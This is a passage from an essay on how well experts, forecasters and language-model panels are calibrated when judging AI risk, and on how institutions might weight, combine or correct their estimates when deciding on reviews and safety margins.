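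A separate information score measures how concentrated the expert's answers are, compared with a background distribution that is usually flat across the range of everyone's answers. For a quantity between 0 and 1, an interval from 0.05 to 0.10 is much more informative than one from 0.03 to 0.90. This score doesn't depend on the true values, so an expert could raise it by giving narrow intervals. The analysts therefore multiply it by the statistical accuracy score. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so narrow intervals cannot make up for poor accuracy.

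The product determines each expert's weight. Experts below a cutoff for statistical accuracy get no weight, and the analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined judgment the best score. The analysts then use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

### How the experts scored

Colson and Cooke describe a panel on the damage from invasive species that ships brought into the Great Lakes. Nine academics, consultants and government scientists answered 41 target questions and 13 calibration questions on matters such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006. The table lists the experts from the narrowest intervals on the target questions to the widest.

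| Expert | Information | Statistical accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.34 | 0.000000002 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.37 | 0.000005 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.097 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 65% |

The expert with the narrowest intervals was the least accurate and the one with the widest was the most accurate, but experts 1 and 5 also gave fairly wide intervals and still scored badly. An equally weighted combination of all nine experts scored 0.044 for statistical accuracy, while the performance-weighted combination, which used only experts 2 and 6, scored 0.93. Their median estimates of the damage were similar, but the equally weighted combination's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

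All nine experts had strong credentials. Asking them to rate one another would probably not have identified the best two. In the few studies of peer ranking that Colson and Cooke review, experts' opinions of their colleagues correlated with the colleagues' years of experience and publication records but not with their measured performance.

The Great Lakes results were not unusual. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 panels, with 322 experts in total, that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Of the 320 experts whose scores they break down, 233 (73%) scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy. If every expert had been calibrated, about 5% would have scored that low by chance. More than half of the 320 scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. In about one panel in five, no expert scored above 0.05.

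An expert can score low because their intervals were too narrow or because their medians were consistently too high or too low. Excessive caution is unlikely to produce a low score. With ten questions, an expert whose intervals all contained the true value, which was above the median five times and below it five times, would still score about 0.55. Most experts who scored below 0.05 were therefore too sure of their ranges or consistently estimated too high or too low.

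Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the data to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. To find out whether the differences between experts were noise, the researchers shuffled each panel's answers among imaginary experts 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Chance would produce that result in two or three studies.

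The shuffling shows that the same people did well or badly across many questions. It can't show how long the difference lasts, because an expert who was tired throughout the session would also do badly on many of them. Still, it is strong evidence against treating all stated confidence as equally reliable.

### Combining a panel without hiding its disagreements

Institutions often want a single range from a panel, and the easiest way to get one is to average the experts' percentiles. But this can erase the disagreement between them. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals, though both experts think the truth is very unlikely to fall there.

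If the analysts average the two probability distributions instead, the combined range covers nearly everything from 0 to 11, with most of the probability at the two ends, so a reader can see that the panel is split. If someone averaged the percentiles, a panel divided between "almost harmless" and "very dangerous" could produce a narrow range in the middle, which would not trigger a review.

The difference in measured accuracy is large. Colson and Cooke found that averaging experts' percentiles produced a combined distribution that scored below 0.05 in 18 of 33 panels. When they instead averaged the distributions with equal weights, the lowest score in any panel was 0.04. Averaging percentiles can also distort best guesses. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was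 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

It is less clear whether performance weights improve on equal weights. Performance weighting gave the better combined score in 31 of the 33 panels, but it was scored on the same calibration questions that had set the weights. In a fairer test, Cooke and colleagues set the weights with 80% of the questions in each study and scored the result on the rest. Equal weighting had an average statistical accuracy of 0.54 and performance weighting 0.43; a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. Performance weighting still had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies because its ranges were narrower.

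Researchers have argued about such tests since 2008, when Robert Clemen examined 14 studies and found that performance weighting did better in nine, a margin that chance could explain. Lin and Cheng then found that it did worse on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) review this dispute in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* and find that performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies, though its statistical accuracy was lower. Cooke, who invented the method, has also argued that Clemen's procedure is biased against it, because Clemen removed one question at a time, and each removal gives more weight to experts who did badly on the missing question.

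The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them that weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

For a review trigger, I would expect calibration to matter more than narrowness, and equal weighting did slightly better on calibration.

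An institution deciding whether to scrutinize a risk further needs a range that contains the truth, even if the range is wide. The equal-weight results also show that a panel can be better calibrated than most of its members, because averaging their distributions turns their disagreements into a wider range. Averaging doesn't provide this benefit when the experts have all relied on the same evidence and make the same mistake.

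### What ten questions can show about one expert

Most panels ask about ten calibration questions, which is enough to identify experts who judge their uncertainty very badly, but too few to confirm that an expert judges it well. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time has a 39% chance of getting exactly nine hits out of ten. An expert whose intervals contain it only 80% of the time has a 27% chance, so nine hits do little to distinguish the two. Five hits or fewer is much stronger evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated expert would score that low less than 0.2% of the time.

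In *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) point out that the usual tests assume that the expert is calibrated. Failing to disprove this assumption does not confirm it, so even the 87 experts who scored above 0.05 were not shown to be calibrated. Their test instead assumes that the expert is badly calibrated until the answers show that the true hit rate is within five percentage points of the stated one.

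In simulations, this test recognized calibrated experts better than a simple comparison of hit rates only when there were about 80 questions or more. Dharmarathne and colleagues consider even 50 an enormous burden on the experts. They also applied the test to 21 experts on geological waste disposal in Japan, who had each answered 16 questions. The best expert's 90% intervals contained the truth 14 times, a hit rate of 87.5%. That result fell on the boundary between passing and failing, where the test decides by random draw, and the expert failed.

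An institution can therefore use a short test to find assessors whose confidence it should distrust, but not to exempt any assessor from review.

### Discussion and the IDEA protocol

Some elicitation methods try to improve experts' judgments before combining them. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts study the questions and answer privately, compare their answers and reasons, and then answer privately again. An analyst combines the second answers. The experts do not have to reach a consensus.

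The protocol uses the question format from Murray and colleagues' model of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts give a range and state how confident they are that it contains the truth. Earlier research had found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they must give a range for a fixed confidence level.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol by email on forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six people answered the first round, and 58 finished the second in eight groups. The researchers converted participants' ranges to 80% intervals and could check 13 of the 14 forecasts. The typical group's intervals contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, without becoming wider on average.

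This brought the groups close to the target of 80%, but the improvement was one extra hit in 13 questions. The study also had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so participants might have improved as much just by taking a second look. Some of the gains came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant changed a forecast of 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per survey tow to 0.6 after looking at the data again, when the true figure was 0.14.

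Hemming and colleagues also found no useful relationship between accuracy and either years of experience or participants' ratings of their own expertise. Performance weights might have improved the results further. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, applied them to the same data and concluded that they can help but nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance.

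### National security officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments about whether statements on international affairs were true. Like people who assess AI risk, these officials must often judge hidden capabilities and intentions from incomplete evidence.

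Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Answering "50%" to every question would have scored 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by always answering "50%".

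The statements the officials thought more likely were true more often, so they knew something about the subject. But their overconfidence cancelled the benefit of that knowledge. According to Friedman, 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgment.

The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman randomly gave some officials one version of a question and others its opposite, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. An AI assessor might likewise judge danger more likely when asked whether a model is dangerous than when asked whether it is safe.

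Some officials, chosen at random, were warned about overconfidence before they began, by spending about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. The warning helped: their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. This is a real improvement for so little effort, but they would still have scored better by answering "50%" every time.

The officials were answering quick surveys, and careful institutional work may be better calibrated. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit that found the analysts underconfident. Two smaller studies of American intelligence judgments had mixed results. Overconfidence is therefore common but not inevitable, and an institution needs to measure its own assessors' calibration before correcting for overconfidence.

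Asking experts for numerical probabilities may have mixed effects. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* found in experiments with security professionals that estimating numerical probabilities magnified overconfidence, especially among the weaker assessors. However, decision-makers who received numerical estimates were more willing to gather further information. Friedman's later survey found no meaningful difference in bias between estimates given in numbers and those given in words. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

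### Do wider intervals go with larger errors?

An expert's 90% intervals can be useful even if they are too narrow and contain the true value less than 90% of the time. If the expert gives wider intervals for harder questions, an institution can use the widths to decide which questions to examine first.

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports three experiments in which people answered 42 general-knowledge questions. Each person tended to give wider intervals when their errors were larger. The average within-person correlations between the logarithms of interval width and error ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Yet participants' 95% intervals contained the truth only 43% of the time. The median participant would have needed intervals 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

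These correlations may exaggerate how well people judge their uncertainty. The questions covered quantities as different as historical dates and the height of Mount Everest, and large quantities tend to produce both wide intervals and large errors. Another result is harder to explain this way. When students could choose between coarse and fine scales for their answers, their hit rates were roughly similar on all but the coarsest scale, which always included the truth. They evidently chose coarser scales when they knew less.

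The relationship reverses when researchers compare people. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) reports that people who give narrower intervals are right less often, but that people more often correctly answer questions that get narrower intervals on average. A likely reason is that some people give narrow intervals whatever they know, whereas a group gives them mainly when a question is easy. The more certain of Friedman's officials also tended to be less accurate, as did the more certain members of the Great Lakes panel.

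An institution should therefore be careful when comparing ranges from different assessors, since a difference in width may only reflect the assessors' habits. If the same assessor gives a narrow range for Model A and a wide one for Model B, the difference probably reflects something about the models.

Researchers also dispute how much of this overconfidence is genuine. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay written with Matthew Mandelkern, argues that asking people for intervals encourages them to trade accuracy for precision, which makes them look far more overconfident than other kinds of question do. Yaniv and Foster had found evidence that people reading estimates make the same trade. They told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987, and 90 percent judged "140 to 150" a better estimate than "50 to 300", although only the wider range contained the answer.

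This can explain part of the problem, but the officials Friedman studied gave single probabilities, not intervals, and were still badly overconfident. The explanation also doesn't make narrow ranges safer to rely on, because an assessor whose colleagues find wide ranges unhelpful has the same reason to narrow their own.

### What a review trigger would miss

Overconfidence weakens a rule that triggers review when experts are uncertain, because the experts will be confident in many of their wrong assessments. Suppose an institution receives 200 claims about AI systems, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen". The experts are 90% sure of 100 claims and 50% sure of the other 100, and the institution reviews only the second group.

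If the assessors are calibrated, 10 of the confident claims and 50 of the unsure ones are wrong, and the reviews cover 50 of the 60 errors, or 83%. If the confident claims are instead wrong 43% of the time, as the officials' 90% judgments were, there are 93 errors and the reviews cover 50 of them, or 54%. Reviewing 100 claims at random would cover about half. With overconfidence this severe, the trigger is barely better than random selection and requires just as many reviews.

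Real AI assessors may do better than officials answering a quick survey. If their confident claims were wrong 32% of the time, as the officials' 10% judgments were, the reviews would cover 61% of the errors. Underconfident assessors would instead send many sound assessments to review.

Raising a risk rating to account for uncertainty has the same weakness. If an institution sets its safeguards by the upper end of an expert's range, a range that is too narrow leads to too little protection. The most overconfident experts have their ratings raised the least, even though they need the most correction.

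## How accurate have expert judgments about AI been?

The evidence on calibration so far comes from fields such as ecology, food safety and world affairs. AI specialists also have a forecasting record, but it covers only part of what a risk assessment needs. Enough time has passed to check many of their forecasts about AI systems' capabilities, test scores and revenue, but not their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The checkable forecasts would be most useful to a risk assessor if their errors were mostly in one direction and the same errors affected estimates of catastrophe.

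### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute also wanted to know whether people who were good at short-term questions held particular views about long-term dangers.

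By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers. Four concerned AI's performance on difficult tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
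| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI did better than both groups expected on all four, and the superforecasters were further off. These shouldn't count as four independent mistakes, though, because the same general advance in language models produced all four results.

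The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The tournament therefore doesn't support a general rule that experts underestimate new technology.

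Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the formula that extended the current trend.

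### The same error again

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of leading AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who give probabilities for questions about AI's progress and effects. The experts include scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

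In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader pointed out beneath the institute's post that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

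The panel also misjudged progress on software tasks, and a small test is less likely to explain this error. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of work by a human expert, that the model completes at a given success rate. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, only 18 minutes short of the year-end forecast.

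Individual forecasters who stated their uncertainty had similar trouble. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with 50% success. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

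METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12. Cotra's range covers only the middle 60% of possibilities. If we assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her 95% range would span a factor of about 10. Her forecast for a date almost a year away was therefore slightly narrower than METR's measurement of an existing model. METR had few very long tasks to test with, which made its estimates for the newest models much noisier than those of 2025. An assessor who gives a narrow range for a future capability may be overlooking how poorly anyone can measure current capabilities.

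### Forecasters who were too fast

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

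Some of the misses were large. As a LEAP panelist, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the order of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

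LEAP's experts had been closer on that question, but it is hard to say how close. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. An early success doesn't refute that forecast, because someone could have made it while expecting the solution at any point in the period. Todd's own forecast, a 7% chance by December 2027, is easier to judge, and Todd calls it "woefully off".

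Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, included numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a development the scenario placed 20 months away would take about 31 months. They got 65% by averaging over categories of predictions. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. At the median pace, the same development would take about 24 months. The size of a forecasting error can therefore depend on how the grader combines the results, even when its direction is clear.

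The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one hit among five settled predictions. All four misses overestimated how fast AI would progress, including predictions that it would make radiologists obsolete and that it would write 90% of code by 2025. But the website collects the loudest public predictions about AI, and people who make such predictions tend to promise a lot, so its sample skews toward optimism. A sample of cautious forecasters would skew the other way.

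Forecasts of AI's wider effects also don't fit the pattern of underestimation. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none have appeared. The one-sided error was therefore limited to forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public of what AI systems could do and how much their makers would earn.

### What this says about catastrophe

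The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The participants' accuracy is therefore not a reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones about the danger from AI, or the reverse.

This may mean that skill at short-term forecasting has little to do with judging catastrophes, or that the participants were too similar for the tournament to reveal a connection, since the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The accuracy scores also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, which would obscure any link between knowing about AI and fearing it. Either way, an institution can't use these scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.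 More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

Catastrophe also depends on more than capability. Someone has to misuse a model, or it has to act dangerously by itself, and defenders and governments have to fail to stop it. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people with the best AI forecasting records earned them on technical questions. The technical forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote years earlier, were mostly accurate, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly were not.

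The record does help in one study of biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They judged that recent AI capabilities could multiply that risk by two to five. Most of the experts had also predicted that AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

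The study combined a forecast of when AI would gain a capability with an estimate of how much harm the capability would add. The forecast was years too late, but that error doesn't show whether the estimate of "two to five times" is too high or too low, because an expert can misjudge when a tool will arrive and still be right about what people would do with it.

When facts may never clearly settle a question, forecasters sometimes ask about opinion instead. For example, LEAP asks its experts how likely it is that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and it defines the term in detail. The median answer in 2026 was 80%. This question can have a definite answer, but the forecast is about the panel's opinion rather than AI itself. Such forecasts are easy to misreport, and the institute revised its first LEAP report after critics pointed out an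 error involving another question of this type.

### Estimates of the danger itself

A few groups have asked experts to estimate the risk directly. In the smallest such study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about the step of a cyberattack on a large company in which criminals develop and install malware. The experts were told that this step succeeds 25% of the time without AI. They then saw five hacking challenges from a test called Cybench, in order of difficulty, and estimated the probability of success if each challenge were the hardest that the criminals' AI model could solve. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole test.

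In this pilot study, experts had 15 minutes for each challenge. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts' answers because those experts had misunderstood the questions. Two groups of experts worked separately from the same material. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later calculated in *Scalable Delphi* that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the estimated effect of the AI models then available was only 5 to 10 points.

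*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios. In seven scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the expected damage. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the test tasks became harder. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

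One reason is that the tests don't cover all the steps. The researchers found no suitable test of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, so they had to infer a model's skill at it from hacking challenges. Jackson and colleagues describe this kind of gap in testing. Consulting more experts would not close it, because they would all be extrapolating from the same hacking challenges.

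The broadest study is the Delphi survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, reported in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

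The survey's definition of catastrophe includes $100 billion in damage or the collapse of something like privacy or democratic norms. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, by one estimate that Murray and colleagues cite. A 10% chance of a catastrophe in this sense is therefore a very different claim from a 10% chance of mass death, and is not comparable to forecasts of human extinction.

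The short deadline means that these estimates can be partly checked. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe and were independent, the chance that none of them did would be 0.9^18, or about 15%. Five years without a catastrophe would then be fairly strong evidence that the panel had been too pessimistic. But the risks overlap. A single AI-assisted attack could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and security vulnerabilities, and the more the risks depend on the same few events, the less surprising it would be if none of them happened. People will also disagree about whether democratic norms have collapsed.

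### Did the outliers admit more doubt?

An institution can't count on experts to give wider ranges when they disagree with the group. Murray and colleagues tested whether the nine experts on ransomware did this. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the plausible range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlation is close to 1 for an expert whose ranges widen as their best guesses move away from the average. The experts varied greatly in how confident they were in assessing their own uncertainty.

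A high correlation would not have proved much either. It would show that experts give wider ranges when they disagree with the group, but the group's average may be wrong. An expert who alone has seen decisive evidence should give a narrow range far from that average, and would get a low score for it. Differences in scale can also inflate the correlation, as they may have in Yaniv and Foster's general-knowledge experiments. If an analyst pools estimates of dollar damage with probabilities, the dollar figures will have both the widest ranges and the largest distances from the average.

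Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, so an institution that looked only at individual experts' ranges would miss about half of it.

### Language models as experts

Panels like these take months, and AI models change faster. Lorenz and Fritz propose a method in which five copies of a language model each play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or an intelligence officer. The copies revise their estimates after reading a summary of the group's answers, as in a human Delphi study.

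To check the method against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's results on a cybersecurity test and asked the simulated experts to predict them from the other agents' results. Across three different tests, estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about five percentage points on average. Their uncertainty ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Human experts in other fields have similarly made good estimates but judged their own uncertainty poorly.

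Discussion reduced the average difference between specialists played by the same model from 2.4 points in the first round to 0.5 points after they read the summary, although the summary added no new information about the world. When different models played the same specialist, the difference fell only from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty, because the final spread understates it.

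The simulated experts in the December 2025 cyber study were also less uncertain than the human experts, especially about highly capable AI, and predicted less total risk. An institution that used them to decide when to look more closely would get the fewest warnings about the most capable systems, which the human experts disagreed about most.

Yet the same method shows how useful it can be to investigate a disagreement. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, their simulated experts gave oddly low estimates of the damage from a successful attack. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The simulated experts' reasoning showed that most had started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human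 median. If they had simply adopted the higher figure as a precaution, they would have come close to the right number without discovering that the question was ambiguous.

Newer AI systems are better forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest on questions from that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that such contests use ordinary questions with clear answers, and that we don't yet know how well the skill carries over to conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Risk models consist almost entirely of conditional questions.

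### When to correct and when to investigate

An institution can use a one-sided record in a way that it can't use doubt in general. Suppose two teams forecast how long it will take AI to reach certain abilities. The first team's last four forecasts were too late by 6, 8, 10 and 8 months. The second team's were too late by 8 months twice and too early by 8 months twice. A common measure of inaccuracy, the mean squared error, divides into two parts:

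mean squared error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the average error and the variance measures how much the errors scatter around that average. For the first team this gives 66 = 64 + 2, and for the second, 64 = 0 + 64.

The teams have been about equally inaccurate, but the first team's error is easier to correct. If the pattern continues, moving its next forecast eight months earlier will remove nearly all of the error. No fixed adjustment would help the second team, which has to find out why its forecasts go wrong or gather more evidence about the case it is forecasting.

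Correcting a bias is different from raising a rating because of low confidence. The correction rests on evidence about where the truth usually lies, and it can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Todd suggests a correction that lengthens a forecast. When an AI company's leaders say that something will happen in six months, he suggests expecting it in six to 18. If the past assessments behind a safety margin under the EU's Code of Practice were consistently too low, it would be clearer to correct the estimate first and keep the margin for the remaining errors.

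Corrections can also go out of date. Todd attributes many of the slow forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last, and reports having adjusted for it by the end of that year. In 2026, the LEAP panel's experts expected AI to have a greater impact on society by 2040 than they had nine months before, and its superforecasters' views had shifted even more in the same direction. An institution that adjusted these newer forecasts by the full size of the old errors might overcorrect.

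An institution can usually correct only part of an estimate of harm. Suppose experts give a 20% chance that a new model has a capability that would triple the risk of an epidemic. The expected risk is then 1.4 times the baseline (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1). If the experts' past 20% estimates of such capabilities came true 60% of the time, the corrected figure is 2.2 times the baseline (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1), and the institution should use it whether or not anyone orders a review. But the tripling is also a guess. If the true multiplier could be anywhere from two to five, the corrected risk is between 1.6 and 3.4 times the baseline, and no record of past forecasts shows which end is closer to the truth. Finding out would take evidence about how attackers work and what stops them.

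## Does doubt about an estimate make the expected harm larger?

Expected harm is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, averaged over everything the experts consider possible. On this measure, doubt justifies a higher rating only if it raises that average above the experts' figure. Whether it does depends on the kind of figure they gave.

### When the figure already includes the doubt

Suppose a system causes a disaster in some unknown fraction of its uses. An assessor can assign probabilities to the possible values of that fraction, and the chance of a disaster on the next use is then the mean of that distribution. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) treats the failure probability of safety-critical software this way. Two assessors with the same mean expect the same harm from the next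 use, however unsure either is about the fraction. If models A and B each have a mean of 1% and a possible loss of 1,000 units, both have an expected harm of 10 units.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has relied on the same reasoning. Its safety goals account for uncertainty implicitly, because they apply to the mean of the probability distribution (NRC 1999). Adding a penalty for doubt on top of a mean counts the doubt twice. For example, experts might report a mean of 0.5%, most of it due to an unlikely but very bad possibility. If each tier represents ten times the risk of the one below, an institution that moves the system up a tier because confidence is low treats a 0.5% risk as a 5% risk.

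Over many uses, doubt can even make a disaster less likely. Suppose one system has a known 1% chance of causing a disaster at each use, while a second system's chance is equally likely to be 0 or 2% at every use. Over 100 uses, both cause one disaster on average. But the chance of at least one disaster is 63% for the first system and only 43% for the second, because the second may be harmless and, if it isn't, causes two disasters on average. If a disaster would end all further use, because nobody would survive it or because the authorities would shut the system down, the second system is safer. For a related reason, Bishop and colleagues warn that a figure that is cautious for one use may not be cautious for a long run of uses.

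### Medians and means

Experts often report a median rather than a mean. For a rare event, the median is usually lower than the mean, because the true rate can be many times higher than the best guess but can't fall below zero.

Risk analysts often describe such a rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Its mean is

median × exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rate's natural logarithm. Suppose the median is 1 incident in 10,000 years. If the expert's 90% interval extends a factor of 10 either way, σ is about 1.4 and the mean is about 2.7 in 10,000. If it extends a factor of 100 either way, σ is about 2.8 and the mean is about 50 in 10,000.

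| 90% interval around a median of 1 in 10,000 | Mean, in 10,000 | Share of the mean from rates above the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 either way | 1.25 | 16% |
| Factor of 10 either way | 2.7 | 40% |
| Factor of 100 either way | 50 | 88% |

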